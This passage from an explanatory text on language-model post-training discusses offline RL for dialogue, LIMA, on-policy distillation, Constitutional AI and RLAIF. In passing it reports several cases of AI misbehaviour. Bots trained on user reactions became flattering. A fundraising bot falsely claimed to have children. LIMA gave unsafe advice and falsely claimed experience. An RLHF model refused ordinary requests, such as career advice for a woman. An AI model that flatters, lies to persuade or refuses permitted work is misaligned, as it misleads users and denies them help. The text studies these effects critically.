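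Jaques and colleagues point to repetition to explain the gap between the untuned model and the best offline bot, since diversity accounts for more than a third of it. They suspect that with so little data the trained bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. They also acknowledge that their rewards did not capture everything that makes a conversation good. The results for the eight bots trained on a single reward support both explanations. All eight scored higher than the bot trained by the same method on the full mixture of rewards, and the bot rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored highest, at 15.48.

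The last column is more troubling for learning from reactions, because users responded most warmly to the Ψ-learning bot yet rated it well below the untuned model. In one of the paper's examples, a bot trained with the KL penalty wishes the user a great day, and the user thanks it and calls it sweet. Such a polite reply is weak evidence that the conversation was good. Bots trained to make users laugh became extremely supportive and cheerful, which looks like an early case of the tendency to flatter seen in models trained on human preferences. Developers have since returned to implicit signals, using the far larger record of people's conversations with deployed assistants.

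The researchers defend the method by arguing that some developers need particular behaviour, such as politeness, even if users enjoy the conversation less. The results support that more limited use. Rewarding positive sentiment made a bot more positive, and worked better than building the same aim into supervised training.

### Training on single replies

Later work had more success with narrower goals. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, trained small models to suggest replies to customer-service staff. A suggestion earned a reward of 1 if it scored close enough in meaning to the human's actual reply on an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. The researchers generated replies with a model that had been through SFT, scored them, and trained the model further on this fixed set.

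The simplest method discarded low-scoring replies and ran SFT on the rest. Another, the Decision Transformer, kept every reply, labelled each with its score during training, and took a high score as input when in use. On a retail dataset, the share of suggestions that were close enough rose from 27.6 percent after SFT to 30.7 percent with filtering and 32.1 percent with the Decision Transformer. PPO, which generated new replies during training, reached 27.4 percent. It also took 1.95 hours per pass through the data, compared with 0.48 for filtering and 1.24 for the Decision Transformer.

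Human raters agreed that the offline methods had improved on their starting point. On 100 examples, they gave the Decision Transformer 2.36 out of 3 for similarity to the human reply and 2.85 for relevance, compared with 1.98 and 2.62 for the SFT model. But training rewarded replies that resembled those of the recorded staff, so a model could learn to ask a clarifying question only where the staff had tended to ask one. Fresh data still had some value, since a version that generated new replies after each pass overtook the Decision Transformer by the fifth pass.

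Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, avoided token-by-token estimates by treating a whole reply as one action. Their method, A-LoL, calculates the advantage of each recorded reply:

$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

$V(x)$ is the reward the reference model is expected to earn on the same conversation. If $V(x)$ is 0.5, a recorded reply that scores 0.7 has an advantage of 0.2 and gets a corresponding weight in training, while one that scores 0.4 is dropped. The method doesn't have to find the best of 20,000 mostly untried tokens, the main source of error in offline Q-learning.

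The researchers tested A-LoL on Anthropic's comparison data, using only the chosen replies and dropping about a third of those. Human judges compared the new model's replies with the chosen replies in the test set. For helpfulness, A-LoL won 53.5 percent of comparisons and lost 30.7 percent. A model trained with DPO won 47.8 percent and lost 42.8 percent, and its replies were more than 50 percent longer. Each result is based on fewer than 140 comparisons. A-LoL also worked well with poor data. On automatic measures, a chatbot trained on downvoted Reddit replies came close to one trained on upvoted replies. For the Anthropic data, however, A-LoL used a reward model, so it still depended on earlier human judgements even though it needed no new ones.

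Neither of these methods plans across turns, which was the main attraction of Q-learning for conversation.

### Imagined conversations

Ordinary recorded conversations may contain few examples of anyone asking the right questions. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, had GPT-3.5 write the conversations instead. It first generated descriptions of a range of people, such as an indecisive traveller or a student new to computing. It then wrote conversations in which an assistant either succeeded or failed with each person, and revised them so that people did not reveal everything about themselves at once. The conversations were complete before training began, so unlike in some later methods, the policy did not interact with a simulated user during training.

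The researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, on these conversations with Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). ILQL learns its values from tokens that appear in the data, then uses them to adjust a language model's probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

$V(s)$ is the estimated value of the conversation so far, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\eta$ at 1, if one token's estimated value is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7. A token with almost no probability under the language model stays unlikely unless its estimated value is very high, so the formula has much the same effect as the KL penalty.

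Twelve people talked to both this model and GPT-3.5, which had instructions to find out about the user. The assistant explained a machine learning concept in one task and recommended holiday activities in the other. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Rating | Teaching: trained GPT-2 / GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 4.3 / 3.4 | 4.1 / 3.8 |
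| Natural conversation | 3.8 / 2.3 | 3.7 / 2.9 |
| Useful questions | 4.0 / 3.3 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.2 / 2.4 | 4.1 / 3.5 |

GPT-3.5 tended to ask its questions as a long survey, while the smaller model asked one at a time and built on the answers. With 50 simulated travellers, the smaller model's first recommendation was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5, and its messages averaged 43 tokens instead of 118. By the end of the conversation the two were almost equally accurate, at 86 and 82 percent.

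Hong and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning improved on copying the imagined conversations. They played difficult users themselves, such as a student who overstated what they knew, and had participants rate the transcripts. In the teaching task, satisfaction was 3.7 for the ILQL model and 1.8 for a model trained by imitation. In the travel task, the two models scored almost the same for asking useful questions, at 2.6 and 2.5. The researchers chose situations in which they expected imitation to fail, and used only three for each task, so the results are weak evidence of how often the advantage would appear.

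They explain this by saying that reinforcement learning can "stitch" conversations together, joining a good opening from one to a good recovery from another. Sodhi and colleagues doubted that this works for generating text. Two different conversations never reach exactly the same sequence of tokens, so there is no shared point at which to join them. Stitching would require the network to treat similar histories as identical, which seems more plausible for large pretrained models than for the small networks of 2020.

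### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Because simulated people tend to be too agreeable, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, started from about 1,000 real conversations in each of two areas, emotional support and charity fundraising. GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation and suggested better things the supporter or fundraiser could have said. Another model, trained on the real conversations, continued the conversation from one of these improved messages, and a language model estimated the outcome. They then used ILQL to train the chatbot on the expanded data, which was five times the original size.

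The idea relies on it being easier to work out what a speaker should have said after seeing the other person's reply. For example, once a donor has said that charities waste money, a model can infer that the fundraiser should have explained where the money goes.

In the fundraising study, 15 people could give away up to $2 or keep it. On average, they gave 57 cents to the hindsight model, 52 cents to a model trained on wholly invented conversations, 51 cents to a prompted GPT-3.5, and 31 cents to an SFT model. The hindsight model's lead over the invented-conversations model and GPT-3.5 could easily be chance, because donations varied widely (its standard deviation was 75 cents). Its advantage was clearer with simulated donors, who gave it 85 cents and the next best model 64, but half of them were designed to be unfriendly or sceptical. In the emotional support study, also with 15 people,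 negative feelings fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the hindsight model and 1.4 with the nearest alternative.

Rewarding a chatbot for donations does not discourage it from lying. In an example meant to show how well the hindsight model adapts, the model tells a parent, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them suffer." This false claim breaks Grice's maxim of quality. The researchers acknowledge that better persuasion could be used for harm.

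### Offline dialogue training since 2025

Researchers still train models on recorded conversations, but now often avoid estimating the value of individual tokens. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) reduces offline RL to a form of supervised fine-tuning in which higher-reward conversations have more influence, and applies it to simulated conversations with assistants that can ask clarifying questions.

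Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, kept Q-learning but gave it far fewer options. Their system tries to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire. At each turn it chooses one of a few persuasion strategies learned from recorded conversations, and a language model writes the message. In the first simulation it persuaded 63 percent of residents, while the same language model without training persuaded 81 percent. When people played the residents, the system did better than the untrained model, with success rates of 79 and 74 percent averaged across the characters. Counted by conversation, it succeeded in 44 out of 54, against 42 for the untrained model.

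The most ambitious continuation is Learn-to-Ask, from Alibaba. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients, 1,600 of them for training. For each turn, a language model read the rest of the recorded conversation and listed what the pharmacist went on to find out. The policy then wrote new questions for that point in the conversation and decided whether to continue or stop. Leaving aside a small term for format and length, its reward was

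$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a)$$

where $R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matched the pharmacist's and 0 if it did not. $R_a$ is 1 for a question aimed precisely at something on the list, 0.5 for a merely relevant one, and 0 for an irrelevant one. The weight $\beta$ sets how much good questions matter. Because the two parts are multiplied, even an excellent question earns nothing if the pharmacist had already finished.

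In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of precisely targeted questions rose from 13 to 41 percent, and the share of conversations stopped at the right point rose from 16 to 93 percent. With SFT on the same conversations, the shares were 8 and 74 percent. The same kind of model judge produced both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. Alibaba then deployed a larger version in a live service that recommends over-the-counter medicines, where conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in past data from a human-staffed service. This is strong evidence of commercial value, but it doesn't show that patients got the right medicine.

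Learn-to-Ask is only partly offline in Jaques and colleagues' sense. Its conversations come from a fixed record, but the policy generates new questions throughout training and a model scores them, so the method does not require estimating the value of unscored questions.

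## LIMA: a thousand written examples

Developers can also train a model to copy good replies, without rewards. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, tested how few replies this takes. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's SFT step alone had used about 13 times as many prompts.

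LIMA tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can already continue a patient explanation, a joke thread or a page of adverts. On this view, fine-tuning mainly determines which of these it produces, so a small set of examples should be enough.

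### Choosing the examples

| Source | Examples | Average reply in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's fiction-writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers wanted varied prompts but replies that sounded alike. They took highly rated questions, and the top answer to each, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They dropped answers that used the first person, referred to other answers, or were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because popular comments there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering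 it. Thirteen examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request.

These choices favoured long, complete answers. The length filter would have removed a one-line clarifying question, and wikiHow articles made up about half of the text. LIMA therefore had little chance to learn when to ask before answering.

Training went through the examples up to 15 times, in fewer than 500 updates. A special token marked the end of each turn so that the model learned when to stop. As training went on, the model's replies improved even though it became worse at predicting unseen answers from Stack Exchange. Because this usual automatic measure was misleading, the researchers picked the final version by hand, using 50 further prompts.

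### Why copying teaches tone quickly

SFT minimises a simple loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example reply, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. The user's message supplies context, but the model does not learn to write it. If the model gives the next token of the example a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only about 0.1.

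The largest corrections therefore come from the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. A pretrained model already gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", so training on that token changes the model little. It gives a lower probability to a reply that opens by acknowledging the question. Such openings also recur across many examples, which all change the model in the same direction, while a particular fact may appear only once.

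Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for this pattern in finished chat models. They took replies from Llama 2 7B Chat and checked how the pretrained version ranked each token. The chat model's token was the pretrained model's top-ranked token at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or refusal, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the beginning of a reply.

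Counting tokens probably understates the effect of the training, because a few early tokens can determine the rest of the reply. A reply to the wedding request that begins with "Is" may become a question about the card, while one that begins with "Here" may become a speech. Once the chat model has written "Here is a speech", the pretrained model will predict many of the same tokens that follow. The two models could therefore match on 99 tokens in 100 even if only one of them would have asked a question when writing its own reply.

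### LIMA against the chatbots of 2023

Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied 65 percent of the comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF. The figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57 percent of the time. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

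That last comparison is the fairest, since both models had the same pretraining. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it does not show that demonstrations work better than RLHF. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. They split into two groups to keep training and test prompts separate, but admit that the groups were in close contact. They rated LIMA's replies to 50 prompts, 43 of which resembled a training example in format, and judged half excellent and 12 percent failures. On 20 prompts of unfamiliar kinds, they judged 45 percent excellent and 20 percent failures.

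LIMA was least reliable when a request was only implicitly harmful. One user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet. LIMA produced an unsafe reply, with guidelines for giving dogs an antihistamine and a false claim to have done so before.

Smaller experiments suggested that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its quantity. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its replies from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise the grade.

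### Thirty dialogues

All 1,000 examples were single exchanges, and as a result LIMA handled longer conversations less well. In six of the researchers' ten live conversations with it, LIMA failed to follow a request within three exchanges. In one, the user asked it to turn its answer about time travel into a fictional essay, and it largely repeated the answer.

The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, edited another 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and retrained the model on all 1,030 examples. In ten conversations based on the same prompts, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The retrained model was clearly better in seven conversations and tied in three.

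The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but the fall in failures is too large to be due to chance. Thirty dialogues apparently taught the model to treat a follow-up as a change to what came before. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, since so few examples are unlikely to have created the ability from nothing.

### A prompt in place of training

If fine-tuning mostly selects a style, a few examples in the prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example exchanges. The example replies engage with the question, set out their points in order and end with a summary. The prompt goes before the user's message, and the pretrained model's weights stay unchanged. OpenAI models graded the replies to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5.

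| Pretrained model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Without any examples, Llama 2 7B scored 2.90.

Prompting worked much less well on the second turn of a conversation. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured this in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) using MT-Bench, in which a model grades the answer to a question and then the answer to a follow-up. With URIAL, Llama 3 8B fell from 6.84 on the first turn to 4.65 on the second, and the pretrained version of GPT-4 fell from 7.96 to 5.04. The tuned version of Llama 3 8B fell only from 8.29 to 7.42, and the finished GPT-4 scored about 9 on both turns.

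Two-turn examples narrowed the gap, as LIMA's dialogues had, raising Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with the tuned model's 7.73. When Zhao and colleagues used the same good examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods scored about the same on the first turn, but fine-tuning scored clearly higher on the second. They also attributed part of URIAL's success to the settings for choosing each token. With those settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

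### When style wins the comparison

Other developers got their demonstrations from ChatGPT instead of writing them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of such data, much of it conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

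The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, a LLaMA model also did so 13 percent of the time before training and 81 percent afterwards. A second reply from ChatGPT also used a list 83 percent of the time. Yet after imitation training, a 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT raised the score to 27, so imitation did work for a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues warn that copying answers from a model that knows more can teach the imitator to guess.

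LIMA's main results came from the same kind of rater, so they may reflect style too. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the maths copy got 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the maths copy's 0.24 percent.

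In the same study, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving as the researchers added more. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that its critics are testing a vague claim, and offer a precise one. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

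$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights, so these ways of adapting a model become comparable. According to the hypothesis, many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

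By this measure, even maths looks fairly superficial. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on school maths problems from below 30 percent to 72.2 percent. For following explicit instructions, the pretrained models came close to their best scores with programs of a little over a megabyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues explain the critics' results by suggesting that higher scores may need far more information. They set no limit on how long a "short" program may be, so their definition measures superficiality without settling whether the original hypothesis was right.

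For conversation, the evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. A few examples can give a capable model a suitable tone and format, and a few dozen more can greatly improve how it handles follow-ups. None of these tests measured whether a model asks for clarification at the right time, and SFT made no clear difference to that timing in the earlier study of grounding by Shaikh and colleagues.

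### What copying leaves out

The SFT loss contains no information about bad replies. Raising the probability of the example lowers that of other replies only because probabilities must add up to 1, so a good paraphrase can become less likely along with a false claim. A model would not learn from a thousand well-judged card messages that a four-minute speech is worse than a slightly dull message. Developers can remove bad examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with replies that guessed at facts needing live data or tools the model lacked. But removing a bad reply stops the model from copying it without teaching the model to avoid it.

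SFT also leaves a model poorly prepared for its own mistakes. It learns to predict each token from the preceding text of a good example, but in use it has to continue from its own output. If each token had a 1 percent chance of departing from anything in the examples, 63 percent of 100-token replies would do so at least once. The examples seldom show how to recover, so one departure can lead to another. In conversation, the problem carries over between turns because a wrong guess stays in the context.

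Training a model on its own replies does not necessarily help. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning the model Qwen3-32B on its own replies, which made it worse at following instructions. The company suggests that each small batch of replies differs slightly from the model's overall behaviour, so training on it changes the model slightly. The remaining replies, generated before training, then no longer quite match what the model would write.

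### On-policy distillation

The current answer to drift is to let the student model write and have a stronger teacher model score every token. For each token $y_t$ in the student's reply, the score is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student, and $c_t$ is everything before the token, including the prompt. *Muted Distillation* (2026) writes the same score as a difference between two logarithms. A positive score makes the token more likely in future and a negative score makes it less likely. Suppose the student answers the wedding request with "Here", to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05. The score is about −2.3. If it begins with "Is" instead, at a probability of 0.2 against the teacher's 0.6, the score is about 1.1.

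This supplies both things that SFT lacks, since the student trains on its own text and gets feedback on which parts of it are bad. The total score, averaged over the student's replies, is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher. RLHF uses the same kind of divergence as a penalty, with the reference model in place of the teacher. According to Thinking Machines, a developer with a suitable reinforcement learning program can switch methods by changing one line.

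The teacher can score a whole reply in a single pass without generating any text. It needs to return probabilities only for the tokens the student generated. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) points out that sending and storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take much more memory and communication.

Scores for each token also help to locate a mistake. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the final answer, which followed predictably from them. Similarly, if the teacher would have asked a question where the student began an unnecessary speech, most of the penalty would fall on the speech's opening words. However, the usual set-up considers only the next token, so the student does not learn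 to plan for the user's reply.

Most of the reported savings come from maths experiments. Qwen's developers started with a model that scored 55.0 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines raised a model's score from 60 to 70 percent with about 2 petaflop/s-days of computing, including the teacher model's share. The company estimated that reaching the same score with more SFT would take about 2 million examples. Training on them would take about 17 petaflop/s-days, and generating them with the teacher model would take another 39. The company extrapolated these SFT figures and calls them optimistic.

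In another test, closer to chat, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with 30 percent chat data, and the model's score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought that score back to 83 percent, and knowledge of the documents rose from 36 to 41 percent. Distillation restored behaviour the model had already learned, which may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

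The method has spread quickly in 2026. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article, lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use it. Their developers train separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, then distil them into one student. The teachers are usually no larger than the student. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment on one eight-GPU machine in which a student learned its teacher's habit of shorter reasoning without any reward for the task. A student can even act as its own teacher after reading the user's next message.

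Some of on-policy distillation's advantage over SFT may come from comparing it with badly tuned SFT. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited a study in which a model carried out household tasks in a text-based game. The published SFT model had succeeded 28.8 percent of the time, but a carefully tuned one reached 75.2 percent, 2.8 points behind on-policy distillation. One correction was to train on the model's action at every turn. The default had used only its last message, a mistake chat developers could easily make too.

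The method also does not fully prevent drift over a long exchange. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher assigned steadily lower probability to the student's text as a task went on, and that longer training did not help. It proposes letting the teacher take some of the turns early in training and gradually handing them over to the student. Both studies concern agents carrying out tasks, and little evidence has yet been published on ordinary conversation.

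### What examples cost, and where small sets survive

Zhou and colleagues described writing their examples as laborious but did not report what it cost. Their 200 handwritten answers came to about 50,000 words. If each answer took half an hour, the set would have taken 100 hours. At that rate, two million answers would take a million hours, so developers who want sets of that size have to use existing text or generate new text.

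Many developers now want sets of that size. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first SFT phase with about 2.27 million general examples and another 658,000 in maths, coding and science. *IronLLM* (2026) reports several million examples, more than a third of them mathematical. SFT now has to prepare models for long reasoning as well as teach them to converse, and more examples help with reasoning.

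Stronger models write most of this material. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book, says that replies from models have largely replaced human ones for instruction tuning, though people remain important where models are weakest. Generated examples are cheaper than handwritten ones but still take computing power to produce. Thinking Machines estimates that generating 400,000 maths examples took about 10 petaflop/s-days, more than twice the computing needed to train on them.

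Small sets of examples are now used mainly to start a behaviour that later training will strengthen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the developers added a little SFT data for each principle, trained those principles with reinforcement learning, and then distilled several teachers into one model. Researchers still reuse LIMA's prompts, for example to train personas.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, offer a reason for this order. Outside examples can introduce behaviour that a model doesn't yet produce reliably on its own. Training on its own replies mostly improves what it already does, although strong guidance can sometimes help it reach difficult lines of reasoning. If a student model never asks whether the message is for a card, its teacher has no such question to score. A few dozen demonstrations might make the question common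 enough for on-policy training to work on.

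## Constitutional AI: feedback from a model that reads written principles

A few demonstrations can get a model to ask a good question some of the time, but making it do so reliably requires a judge that can tell better replies from worse ones. In interactive RLHF, that judge is a paid worker. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave part of the judging to a language model, which compared replies using a list of short written principles they called a constitution.

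The work followed Anthropic's weekly retraining project and tried to fix a fault in it. Workers in that project had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive messages, so the model often refused to answer. After one objectionable message, it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. When someone asked it for the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond. This reply satisfies Miehling and colleagues' maxim of benevolence but not their maxim of transparency, because the user never learns what the objection was. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and always explain why.

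The model's judgements replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People still supplied all the labels for helpfulness.

### Rewriting replies

Anthropic began with a model that it had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, and that therefore tended to go along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model offers tips. A program then picked one of 16 principles at random and prompted the model to criticise its reply using that principle and rewrite it. The table shows the results over four rounds.

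| Round | The model's criticism | The rewritten reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply gives practical advice on committing a crime | Advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes |
| 2 | None | Almost unchanged |
| 3 | The reply should point out that theft is illegal | Adds that theft harms others and asks the user not to commit a crime |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | Leaves out the law and adds general advice to behave ethically |

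The third criticism was mistaken, because the reply had called theft illegal since the first rewrite. Nobody had mentioned children, but one of the 16 principles is about whether a reply is suitable for them, which probably explains the fourth criticism.

Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate, yet the first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. When they scored the rewrites with reward models trained on human labels, harmlessness rose with every round, while helpfulness fell. With large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism worked almost as well, but the researchers kept the criticism step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

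They then used the rewrites for SFT, pairing each one with the original message and leaving out the criticism. The set covered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had generated the rest. To keep the new model helpful, the researchers also included two ordinary replies to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts. This phase produces the kind of demonstrations that the LIMA researchers wrote by hand, but in much larger numbers.

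### Comparing replies

In the next phase, the newly trained model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually one with only pretraining, received the conversation, both replies and a principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. One principle asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model had to continue the text with "A" or "B", and the researchers turned its probabilities for the two letters into a label:

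$$q = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Suppose reply A to the grocery request explains the objection to theft and mentions food banks, while reply B only refuses. If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.48 and "B" 0.12, $q$ is 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits this label exactly will score A higher than B by $\log(q/(1-q))$, or about 1.4. Training on the fraction worked much better than rounding it to 1, because the feedback model's confidence predicted fairly well how often it was right.

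The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually settled on one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the difference at about 0.4.

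"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" trained one reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded exactly as in RLHF. The finished model told the user who wanted to steal that stealing can seriously harm staff and other customers, and suggested assistance programmes, getting a job or asking family for help. It ended by saying that it cared about the user's wellbeing and was there to support them. A model trained on human labels for both qualities had answered, "I'm sorry. I won't respond". The new reply explains its reasons more fully, but it breaks the maxim of quantity by saying rather more than it needs to.

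### How well it worked

Crowd workers talked to pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted these choices to Elo scores, in which the gap between two models indicates how often workers prefer one to the other. Models trained with AI feedback were clearly the most harmless, and at a given level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the model trained on human labels for both qualities. The model trained only on rewrites was both more harmful and less helpful than that human-feedback model, so the comparison phase accounted for much of the improvement.

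The comparison between human and AI judges was unfair because Anthropic tested the rival model by a different standard from the one used to train it. The workers who ran the tests were told to prefer a reply that explained itself over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the workers whose labels had trained the rival had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. The experiment does demonstrate a practical advantage of AI feedback, since a developer who changes its mind about a norm can rewrite a few sentences and have a model relabel the data. At the prices Lambert gives, 182,831 human comparisons would cost at least $180,000, and the same number from a model less than $2,000.

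### The same replies, labelled by people and by a model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a much cleaner comparison at Google. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's comparison data. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 Large gave to the same pairs of replies. They then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family. People ranked the results without knowing the scores. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first model named, with length-adjusted figures in brackets.

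| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71 (59) | 63 (61) |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73 (61) | 64 (61) |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50 (47) | 52 (50) |

The small differences between AI and human feedback could easily be due to chance. For harmlessness, people rated each reply separately and judged 88 percent harmless after AI feedback, 76 percent after human feedback and 64 percent after SFT alone. Unlike Anthropic's test, this measure does not penalise evasion, so a model that refused every request would score 100 percent.

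The tie on helpfulness is surprising because the AI labels often differed from the human ones. With its best instructions, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on helpfulness 69 percent of the time. On comparisons held back from training, the reward model trained on AI labels matched people's choices 68 percent of the time, and the one trained on human labels 76 percent. Some of that gap must be noise in the human labels, and some may reflect habits of Anthropic's workers that other people do not share. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reliably predict how good a policy it will produce.

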